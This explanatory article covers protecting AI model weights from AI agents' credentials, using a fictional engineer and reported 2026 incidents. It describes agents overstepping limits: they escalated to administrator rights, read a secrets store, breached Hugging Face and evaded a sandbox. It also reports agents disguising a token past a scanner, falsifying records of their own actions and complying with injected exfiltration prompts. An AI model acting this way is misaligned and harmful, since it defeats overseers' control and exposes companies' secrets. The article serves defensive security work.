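# Keeping model weights out of reach of AI agents' credentials

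## How an agent's credentials can lead to model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture (a much shorter description of how the model's parts connect) and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. The familiar worry is theft by spies, criminals or dishonest employees. A newer one is the AI agents that a company's own engineers use. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing code or submitting jobs to a computing cluster. AI companies often give these agents the access rights of the employee using them. If those rights cover the storage that holds weights, a misled, hijacked or overreaching agent can reach it too.

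### Where the copies sit

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, collected estimates of both costs. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These prices are dated, but stealing the weights still avoids the cost of training.

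A company usually has more than one copy of a model's weights to guard. Machines fail during long training runs, so the training system regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training that let the run resume. Researchers load checkpoints to train them further on narrower tasks or to measure what they can do. The company also runs copies for its own staff and on the servers that answer the public. RAND treats each of these four uses as a separate environment to protect and adds a fifth, in which another organization runs the model on its own premises.

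The environments differ in how much direct access to the weights people need. A public service keeps the weights in its servers' memory and sends out answers, so customers don't need the weights themselves. Researchers write new code against checkpoints every day, compare versions, convert formats and leave temporary copies behind. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, one of which is to find an additional, less secure copy.

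Nobody can cancel leaked model weights the way an administrator can cancel a leaked password. A copy works as well as the original, and whoever has it can copy it again before the developer notices the first loss. The developer's safeguards also do not apply to the copy, because banning accounts, filtering requests and watching for misuse all happen on the developer's own servers. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. If a company discovers that an agent has sent a checkpoint to an outsider, it can revoke the agent's access to stop it from sending more copies, but it cannot undo the leak.

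### What a credential permits

When a program requests a file from a storage service, the service makes two checks. Authentication establishes which identity is making the request, and authorization establishes whether that identity may perform the requested action on that file. A credential is anything that proves identity or permission for these checks, such as a password, a key, a token or a logged-in session. Both people and programs have credentials. A nightly job, for example, typically uses a service account, which belongs to the program and has its own permissions.

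Many of these credentials work for whoever presents them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-bound logins for agents, includes this in its criticism of the credentials agents get today, which it calls "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". "Ambient" means that anything running in the same environment can use them, and "exportable" means they still work after someone copies them elsewhere.

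The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. Organizations endorse it far more often than they achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Most of the excess is standing access, which stays in force whether or not a current task needs it.

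Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. An administrator can list what a payroll program needs to do because it does the same few things every month, but a coding agent decides what to do as it goes. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what actions it will need to take. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them broad tools and credentials at the start.

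Parkinson and colleagues describe an ordinary case in which a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token and asks it to summarize the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but the token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would be enough for this task, but it wouldn't work when the user next wants a broken build fixed.

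### How a staff agent comes by its rights

Ruth, a fictional engineer, runs evaluations at an AI company. Her account can read the checkpoint store because some of her tests load checkpoints directly. When one of her evaluation scripts stops working, she asks her agent to fix it.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent runs inside Ruth's logged-in session and inherits her permissions. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs with a real user's permissions by default. OpenAI then puts it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. In the default mode, the agent can write only inside its working folder and has no internet access unless the user grants it, but it can read files almost anywhere. The Windows version runs commands under separate local accounts that cannot read the user's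 profile folder by default, but OpenAI values read access enough that the installer gives those accounts access to the folder.

An agent with broad reading rights can also gain further access through secrets stored on the machine. Developers' tools keep keys in configuration files and environment variables (settings that every program in a session can read), and an agent that can read those can use the keys. Companies can reduce the number of secrets exposed this way. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping the login credentials for Codex and its connected tools in the operating system's protected keyring. Other tools on an engineer's laptop may not protect their credentials as well.

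The company can also give the agent its own account, which administrators can restrict and revoke without affecting Ruth's. This makes logs easier to read, but it is safer only if the account's access stays narrow. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent that serves many developers and gathers enough access to help all of them. An employee with no right to a repository can then ask the agent to fetch its contents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit a user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two.

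### Four routes from agent to weights

An agent can do more than its account's listed permissions show. Parkinson and colleagues use a better measure, effective authority, which covers every operation the agent can cause, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. This authority can extend to model weights by four routes.

**Reading storage directly.** Ruth's agent is trying to work out why the script fails on loading. It opens the checkpoint through her session, without needing to break in, and copies it into a working folder to inspect it. Goel describes the same pattern in the cloud, where an agent uses the credentials in its container to read storage buckets while it processes untrusted code. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices. This is sound advice, but it doesn't prevent this kind of access,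 because the session on Ruth's laptop gives the agent access to the server.

**Using a credential found nearby.** Suppose the company has barred agents from using staff sessions to reach the store. When Ruth's agent is refused access, it searches her configuration files, finds a storage key she saved months ago for another project, and tries it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar search inside the company, in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began looking through environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) lists six recurring faults in how organizations set up coding agents, including reusable credentials that grant more access or last longer than the task needs.

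**Submitting code that a more privileged job runs.** Ruth asks her agent to edit the evaluation script. That night, a job whose service account can load every checkpoint runs the new version, which writes the weights to a shared folder. The agent never accesses the store itself. Goel calls automated build-and-deploy pipelines "privilege amplification" mechanisms because an agent in a tight sandbox can trigger workflows that run with production credentials. This looks like the hardest route to close at an AI company, where writing code for jobs that load models is a large part of research. Removing the agent's own access to the store would not close it, and the agent can't do the work it was given without permission to edit the script.

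**Changing permissions.** Ruth's agent discovers that her team manages the store's access list, and it adds its own account to the readers. This takes a rarer kind of right, which is why Amazon's cloud service classifies permissions management separately from reading and writing. Parkinson and colleagues sketch a pricing scheme for agents' access in which reading could carry a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The change also outlasts the task unless someone reverses it, so a single edit can give the agent access in every later session.

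Goel tested versions of two of these routes by giving a simple agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, five tools and running each scenario ten times without defenses. The agent accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten runs of one scenario, and a pipeline script sent secrets out in all ten runs of the other. The scenarios were designed to provoke such behavior and the samples are tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents misuse access in ordinary work. They indicate that an agent needs no special skill to use an open route. That these routes could also lead to model weights is an inference from how access control works. The incidents Anthropic describes involve code repositories, a production database and login tokens, but no checkpoints.

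### Why an agent would take one, and why limits on credentials help

One reason is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an indirect form, where the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the agent will retrieve, from a direct form, where the attacker gets it into the user's own request. A comment in a code library that Ruth's script imports would be enough for the indirect form. Anthropic carried out the direct form in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt, whose setup steps included an instruction to read the machine's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The company's model, Claude, complied in 24 of 25 attempts with that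 prompt.

An agent may also misread its task. It might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or treat "fix the loading problem" as permission to move what is being loaded. Anthropic mentions a case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have been someone else's.

An agent that understands what the user wants may also deliberately work around a restriction to achieve it. Anthropic calls the mild version of this overeagerness and distinguishes it from misalignment proper, where a model pursues a goal of its own. The company said it did not currently see such misalignment in practice. The distinction matters less for storage security than for training, since both kinds of agent may use a key that nobody meant them to have. Persistence makes the problem worse.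 OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model often kept looking for ways around its sandbox where earlier models had given up.

Changing what the agent decides requires a different fix for each cause, since training against injected text does little to prevent honest mistakes and clearer instructions do little to stop an attacker. Supervision covers more of the causes but still lets some harmful actions through. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts its coding agent shows them. Its automated alternative, a second model that reviews actions before they run, let through 17% of a set of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

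A limit on credentials can be enforced without judging the agent's motives. The storage service checks each request against the credential's permissions and refuses any that exceed them, whether the request began with an attacker, a misunderstanding or excess zeal. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues for this approach because it finds the same root cause behind injection and misused authority: agents exercise real authority based on model judgments that may be wrong or manipulated. Its example is close to Ruth's: permission to fix a failing test should not include permission to rewrite the pipeline that runs the test. Anthropic makes a similar point about theft, that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it.

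The protection fails if the agent can reach another usable key, get a privileged job to run its code unchecked, or edit the permissions, or if the service enforcing them has a flaw. It also doesn't help when the task seems to require the weights, as Ruth's might, though her script probably needs the model's answers to a set of test questions rather than the file itself. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them.

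Four measures follow from this, and companies can combine them:

- **Scoped tokens** replace an engineer's full session with credentials valid only for named actions on named resources, usually for a short time.
- **Separate environments** keep the machines where staff and agents write code (the research environment) apart from those where anyone can read, load or copy weights (the weight environment). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call their isolated version a weight enclave.
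- **Narrow weight-access interfaces** let other systems use the weights through a limited set of operations, such as submitting test questions and receiving answers, without copying them.
- **Multi-party authorization** holds back a sensitive operation, such as exporting a checkpoint or changing who may read the store, until at least one further authorized person approves it.

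## What OpenAI's agents did with shared and inherited access in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI described two kinds of event in which its agents used more access than anyone had intended. In one, a long-running model that staff were using for their work logged in to machines it had no good reason to enter. In the other, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator rights over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The staff model is closer to Ruth's agent. The test agents went much further, but they worked under weaker safeguards and on tasks that encouraged breaking into systems.

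### A staff agent among its owner's machines

The long-running model had become known in May for disproving an old conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use, paused it after the model misbehaved, and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. To test the new safeguards, the company replayed past sessions in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. In one missed case, OpenAI reports, the model found that a resource was gone and began exploring. It logged in to other live machines under its owner's namespace and tried, but failed, to enter machines belonging to other employees.

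A namespace is a named section of a shared computing cluster, to which administrators can attach separate permissions. Suppose Ruth has five machines running in her namespace and her agent is working on one of them. If the agent logs in to the other four, the cluster treats the login as Ruth's own and allows it. It refuses a login to a colleague's machine because Ruth has no right to be there either. OpenAI does not say which control stopped its model or which credentials the model used, but the natural reading is that the permissions kept employees out of each other's machines without separating an agent's task from everything else the same employee had running.

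That arrangement makes sense for people, since Ruth needs no protection from herself. But when an agent works in her name, what it can reach depends on what she has running that day. OpenAI's "low severity" label is fair for a login that did no reported harm, but the same login would be serious if one of the other machines had a checkpoint loaded. OpenAI does not say what the machines held or mention weights in this account. In another missed case, the model's commands were hanging, so it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out, but if it had run, only the model's permissions would have limited the damage.

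The failed logins are weak evidence that the boundary between employees is strong, because OpenAI does not report how hard the model tried and a replay reproduces the original session imperfectly. The same model had once spent an hour finding a flaw in a sandbox so that it could post its results publicly on GitHub, despite an instruction to post them only to the company's Slack. In another case, a scanner blocked an action because it contained an access token, and the model disguised the token to get it through. Unlike a permission check, a scanner has to recognize what it should stop, so a persistent model can look for ways to disguise it.

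### One package credential for many workloads

The Hugging Face intrusion grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own isolated container without direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI ran a package service, JFrog's Artifactory, inside its research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026, many workloads used the same credential for this service.

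What OpenAI calls a reader credential let agents do more than read. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in the service, which they could do without exploiting a vulnerability. The notes grew into a message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone could pass on what they found. The service was not designed to hide its users from one another, and tighter permissions might not have prevented the board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied a later version of it and found that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to post.

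On June 26, agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service and used it to give the shared credential administrator rights. Within 22 minutes they had also created two administrator accounts. This was an example of the permission-changing route. The new accounts would have kept working even if OpenAI had fixed the flaw and withdrawn the shared credential that evening. Over the following week, agents ran their own commands on the service and posted credentials to the board for others to use.

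OpenAI discovered the compromise on July 5. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and started a rebuilt copy. This closed the June route to administrator rights but left others open. By July 8, an agent had restarted the message board with requests that needed no credential (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026), and agents had regained internet access through the service. On July 9, the rebuilt service issued the agents anonymous tokens valid for a year. They tried to raise those tokens to administrator rights but failed.

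The agents collected credentials outside OpenAI in much the same way. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain production credentials, and by July 13 they had downloaded four private code repositories. Through the board, a credential found by one agent was soon available to hundreds. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

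### From the package service to the secrets store

On July 13, agents used another flaw to run code on the package service and take its signing key. OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft. The service used the key to mark credentials as genuine, so anyone who had it could make new ones, and revoking a stolen credential would do little to keep them out. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the key material in a part of the service's storage that anyone in the environment could read without logging in. They used it to make a new administrator credential, which the service accepted.

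On July 19, agents also gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the package service. SC Media, reporting on OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, attributes this partly to harvested credentials and to service accounts that OpenAI had misconfigured. From there the agents reached tokens for three more systems: the service that stores the company's secrets for this environment, the identity service that controls permissions, and the platform that automatically builds and deploys code.

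A secrets-management service is a central store from which programs fetch the passwords and keys they need. Using one is good practice because it keeps secrets out of scripts and configuration files, but a credential that opens the whole store gives access to every secret in it. The agents read 956 secrets, including master keys for the package service and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. In its timeline, OpenAI calls this a "full enumeration" of the service, which suggests that the agents' credentials could list everything in it. The agents also tested what their tokens permitted in the identity service, but OpenAI does not report what they found. OpenAI says agents used the credentials to create public entry points in its cloud, which may have exposed a limited part of the container infrastructure to the internet.

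### Four chances to notice

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July 19.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know of the board or its significance |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
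| July 5 | While restoring the package service after an outage, responders found an unauthorized user and other signs of an administrator-level compromise | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from the package service's roles | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |

The June decision to let the run continue looks the worst in hindsight. The responders already knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way through the network. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator rights the day before. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to continue. Stopping the run would have halted those agents, but the administrator accounts would have stayed in place for the next run unless someone also checked the service's user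 list. Nobody reported finding an unauthorized account until the agents had overloaded the service. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that the outage prompted the investigation.

Monitoring raised an alert on July 19, but responders were slower than the agents. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 UTC, two hours and forty minutes after the alert and almost three hours before responders began to stop the runs. A person can easily take two hours to read one alert and call a colleague. Credentials that expire in minutes would have limited what the agents could do in that time if the agents had been unable to issue themselves new ones, but here they could. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and OpenAI connected the activity to the breach that Hugging Face had announced on July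 16.

### The emergency handling of weights

OpenAI also restricted access to the weights of the research model behind most of the intrusion. By July 23 staff had reportedly shut down all workloads using that family of models and locked down the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. According to the technical report, OpenAI isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations, and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting data again under new keys. In a July 28 update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) described the model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. The outside investigators working at OpenAI's offices could not query it either.

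Before these steps, OpenAI had kept copies of the checkpoints in ordinary research locations. On July 29, six days after the lockdown, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI had missed this checkpoint while searching for copies during the emergency, so it may not have had a complete list. RAND's warning about additional, less secure copies applies here. The technical report does not make clear whether the locked-down family includes the different model whose agents forged the new administrator credential on July 19. It describes no comparable step for GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that played a smaller part in the intrusion.

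Locking the weights away stops staff and agents from running the model again. It does not imply that an agent had touched the files. Rekeying is slightly more suggestive of access, because companies replace keys when somebody may have seen the old ones, but it is also a sensible precaution after any breach of this size. OpenAI does not give its reason.

OpenAI has not said whether the agents reached any model weights. Its technical report does not state whether the compromised cluster could connect to checkpoint storage, or whether any of the 956 secrets would have opened that storage. The report neither says that an agent listed, read or copied weights nor rules it out. The company says the events did not affect customer data or the function and availability of its products, but those categories do not cover weights. The only item of its own that OpenAI specifically describes as going to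 an external site is the package service's signing key.

No independent review has established whether the agents could reach model weights. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the technical report attributes no finding about weights to CrowdStrike. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 agent transcripts. Their agreed scope ended on July 13 and excluded the extent of the security compromise. They had no transcripts of the July 19 activity, so they could not assess what those agents were able to reach.

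Members of Congress objected to these limits. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that the investigators could not examine the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the audit, and Senator Hawley, opening a Senate inquiry, wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Public discussion has mostly left out the weights. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists the agents' prompt as an omission but does not mention the weights. One commentator who did mention them, therealartificialintelligence, in *…but have the weights left the server?*, demanded that OpenAI show that no copy of the model was running elsewhere, but conceded that such a copy did not seem very likely.

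The agents probably weren't trying to copy model weights. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their answers, and neither they nor OpenAI describe an agent looking for weights to copy. But this evidence, mostly from before July 19, is about what the agents wanted and does little to show what they could have opened.

The agents' tampering also makes it harder to determine whether anyone read the weights. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, all in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. A convincing finding that nobody read the weights would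 require storage logs that the agents could not alter, but on July 19 the agents held credentials for part of the monitoring system.

### How much applies to staff agents

The test agents differed from Ruth's in ways that made an intrusion more likely. OpenAI had asked them to exploit software and had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking. It also ran them without the instructions and action reviews that accompany its products. Some were allowed far more reasoning than customers get. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most agents its staff used for coding, but not that of the agents in these evaluations.

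OpenAI later tested the effect of the missing safeguards and found that the instructions and tooling of its public ChatGPT product could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what behavior to look for, but an effect that large is still good reason not to treat the July events as a forecast of what staff agents will do. The remaining risk to a company depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI does not give, and on how many sessions the company runs.

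The hacking test does not explain all of these incidents. The first agent that OpenAI describes attacking the package service, on May 8, was filling in a spreadsheet during a training run. The task referred to online files that the agent could not open, so it tried to reach the internet through the service and failed. The agent that left the first message on May 12 was trying to get a missing protein database file. Those runs also lacked the product safeguards, but the tasks were ordinary, and staff agents often run into dead links and missing permissions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

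For staff agents, starting access matters more than how inclined they are to break in. The test agents began with a credential for fetching packages and had to find several previously unknown flaws to reach the secrets store. An agent in Ruth's session begins with access to everything Ruth can open. OpenAI's long-running model does not seem to have needed a flaw to enter its owner's other machines. A staff agent could therefore be much less inclined to break in than the test agents were and still reach weights more easily, because in the simplest arrangement it doesn't need to break in.

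A narrow credential did not contain the agents, because they escaped its limits by attacking the package service that enforced them. The damage then depended on what an administrator of that service could reach. If the environment holding the weights had accepted no credentials issued or stored in the research environment, reading 956 secrets there would not by itself have given access to the weights. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its storage worked that way in July.

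## Credential brokers and short-lived scoped tokens

OpenAI's test agents collected credentials from a public dataset, open storage and a secrets service, and used them wherever the credentials were accepted. A credential broker makes this harder by keeping the real credentials away from the agent. The broker either makes authenticated calls for the agent or gives it a scoped token.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, includes a well-documented credential broker. NVIDIA's NemoClaw agent package runs on top of OpenShell. NVIDIA designed OpenShell for coding agents in general rather than for protecting weights, but a company could put the broker between an agent and a checkpoint store.

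### One request through the broker

Suppose Ruth's agent runs in OpenShell and needs last night's error log, which is stored in an Amazon S3 bucket. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes the two components that handle the request. The gateway is a central service that holds credentials and policies. Each sandbox also has a supervisor that starts the agent as a restricted process and sends its traffic through a proxy, which inspects each request before it leaves.

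After Ruth logs in, the gateway checks the signature, issuer, intended recipient and expiry of her login token, then reads her role from it, according to NVIDIA's *Gateway Authentication*. It checks narrower permissions only if an administrator turns that check on.

Each OpenShell sandbox has its own identity. Its supervisor gets a token from the gateway instead of using the user's. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that putting a user's certificate in a sandbox would "collapse user and sandbox trust boundaries". OpenAI's long-running model could enter its owner's other machines, apparently because the cluster treated everything the owner ran as one identity. In OpenShell, if one sandbox uses its credential to request another sandbox's configuration, the gateway refuses and raises a high-severity alert, even if the same user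 started both.

Before the agent requests the log, the gateway obtains the storage credential from Amazon. It requests to assume a role, a set of permissions that an administrator defined in advance, and receives temporary keys for that role. The agent never receives these keys. The environment variable that would normally hold a key instead holds a placeholder, a meaningless string that stands for the credential.

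NVIDIA's *Providers* describes two checks that the proxy makes when the agent sends a request. The network policy must allow this program to contact this destination, and the credential's own settings must cover the destination's host, port and path. Suppose injected text causes the agent to send its GitHub placeholder to an upload site that the network policy allows. The proxy refuses, because the GitHub credential is valid only for GitHub's addresses. An earlier version lacked the second check, which NVIDIA's *Providers v2* listed as future work, so the proxy could have replaced a placeholder sent to any allowed site with the real key.

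If the request passes, the proxy signs it with the temporary keys and forwards it to Amazon, which checks it again against the role's permissions. The agent receives the log without holding a key that it could leak. The gateway normally renews the keys before they expire. If it doesn't, the proxy rejects requests that depend on them.

The supervisor logs each request's program, destination, decision and sandbox, but not the secret. It also gives the request an identifier that links its records. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* describes this logging as best-effort. When a queue of 1,024 lines fills up, the supervisor drops new lines instead of holding up traffic. A missing record would therefore not prove that nobody had read a checkpoint, so a company would also need the storage service's own log.

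By default, the proxy logs requests that break its rules about methods or paths but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to learn what an agent needs, then switching to blocking. Until a company makes that switch, these requests fail only if Amazon's role doesn't permit them.

An agent can still use a key that a broker hides from it. If the gateway's role can read checkpoints and the proxy allows the request, Ruth's agent can fetch a checkpoint without seeing any credential. The permissions behind the placeholder therefore matter more for protecting weights than the secrecy of the key.

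### The standards underneath

Most such designs build on OAuth, a web standard that lets a program act on a user's resources without learning the user's password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticizes the standard because ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use, and because their scopes cover kinds of operation, such as reading files, rather than the particular file a task concerns. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists extensions that help with the second problem. One restricts which service will accept a token, and another lets a program specify the access it is requesting in structured detail.

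A broker can allow fewer kinds of requests than the token it holds would permit. NVIDIA's *Configure Experimental Runtime Identity* describes an optional NemoClaw feature with a configuration profile for Microsoft's directory service. With this configuration, a proxy adds the token only to requests for the signed-in user's own profile. In NVIDIA's test, a request for the list of all users failed before the token left the proxy.

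**Token exchange** lets a program trade one token for another that suits a particular service. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* describes a version for customers in which the program sends its existing identity token and names both the provider that issued it and the service account it wants to use. The standard can also record delegation, so that a token identifies both Ruth and the agent acting for her. This improves logs, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the permissions being delegated. If Ruth's agent passes work to a second agent, nothing in the standard automatically reduces what the second agent may do.

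**Key-bound tokens** address theft. In DPoP, a common form, the program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The token contains a fingerprint of the public key. With every request, the program signs a short statement containing the method, the address, the time, a one-time identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

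*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested an implementation with eight cases fixed in advance: valid use, an action outside the token's scope, a stolen token without its private key, the wrong key, a replayed statement, and statements with the wrong method, address or token hash. The implementation handled all eight correctly, which shows that the code follows the design but does not measure how often agents attempt misuse. Key binding does little against a hijacked agent that can still ask for signatures, so the private key belongs with the broker or in hardware.

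**Workload identity** lets a program authenticate without a stored password. The platform running the program issues it a short-lived document that proves its identity. SPIFFE is an open standard for these documents. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* explains how a customer's program can exchange one for a short-lived OpenAI token without storing a long-lived key. The method also works for Codex. At Ruth's company, workload identity could have removed the need for the old storage key that her agent found in her configuration files and tried.

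### The intersection rule

These standards carry permissions but do not determine which permissions an agent should have. A useful rule is to grant only what three separate limits all allow:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ task's needs ∩ environment's limits

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the items that all the sets have in common. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies intersection to the permissions of everyone in a chain of delegation, so an agent can never do more than the least-privileged party it acts for. For weights, the intersection also needs to include the environment, because Ruth herself is allowed to read checkpoints.

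The table below shows how the rule works when Ruth asks her agent to fix the evaluation script. The last column lists the contents of a token that lasts 15 minutes.

| Operation | Ruth may do it | The task needs it | The research environment allows it | The token permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the script on a separate branch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read last night's error log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
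| Run the script on a small dummy model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read another team's private logs | No | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Download a missing package from the open internet | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| Delete old evaluation results | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read or copy a checkpoint | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change who may read the checkpoint store | Yes | No | No | No |

The agent can also do harm with the token. For 15 minutes, it can make the permitted requests any number of times. It can run a wasteful test or put a bad change on the branch, and that change stays there after the token expires.

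The task column is the hardest to fill in because somebody has to turn "fix the script" into a list of operations, and the agent often doesn't know at the start what the fix requires. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* used a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources for each task. Software can derive such a list from the user's words, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. The same survey notes that the list has to cover more than which tools the agent may use. A token that lets the agent use a file reader on any file path is still broad.

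The limit in the environment column does not depend on how the software interprets the request. If the software wrongly decides that Ruth's task needs a checkpoint, the research environment is still not permitted to provide one. An administrator can set that limit once for everyone, without predicting each task.

### What tests of agents have found

Recent tests suggest that agents given broad access often use more of it than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models tasks with six tools each, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. The researchers checked that the ordinary tools were enough to complete the tasks. Parkinson and colleagues, citing what appears to be the same benchmark, report that across 544 scenarios, six of the eleven models used an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time.

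*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) gives an example of the choice. A user asks the agent to change one employee's manager, and one of the available tools uses master credentials to change manager records across all company directories at once. The paper also summarizes earlier findings that models pick stronger tools more often after a temporary failure. Ruth's agent starts from a failure, so a research environment may often produce this behavior.

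All of this can happen without an attacker. *FORTIS* (2026), which tests agents under ordinary conditions, describes two habits behind it. When a request involves several items, models choose a tool that covers everything over repeated use of the single-item tool. When the permitted tool lacks an optional feature, they switch to a more powerful one. The scenarios are artificial, and the rates will vary with the tools available. Still, a company shouldn't count on an agent choosing a tool that only sends test questions when it also has a checkpoint reader.

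*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) provides the clearest evidence for enforcing limits outside the model. The researchers put a two-sentence note on a web page and sent browser agents there on unrelated tasks. The note led agents built on two commercial models to approve an access grant or register an address for automatic notifications, though their tasks mentioned neither. Without a defense, this happened in all 73 attack runs of the main evaluation.

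The researchers then tried two ways of applying the rule that only the user's task can authorize a grant. When they stated the rule in the instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 attacks that sought an access grant still succeeded. When the service enforced it, none of 70 attacks succeeded, although the agent sent the forbidden request every time. Legitimate grants still went through.

The result depends on the service having an exact list of what the task named. This was simple here because the researchers wrote the tasks and ran the website on their own machine. The test supports checking requests at the storage service, but it does not show how well a company can write that list for a week of messy research.

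### Renewal and speed

A 15-minute token limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but it doesn't necessarily limit the agent, because a broker can keep renewing the token. In NemoClaw's tests, NVIDIA confirmed that a process launched after a renewal received the same placeholder as before, while the service received the new token. Renewal keeps a long task from failing halfway through, but it also means that an attacker who hijacks the agent can still use its access hours later.

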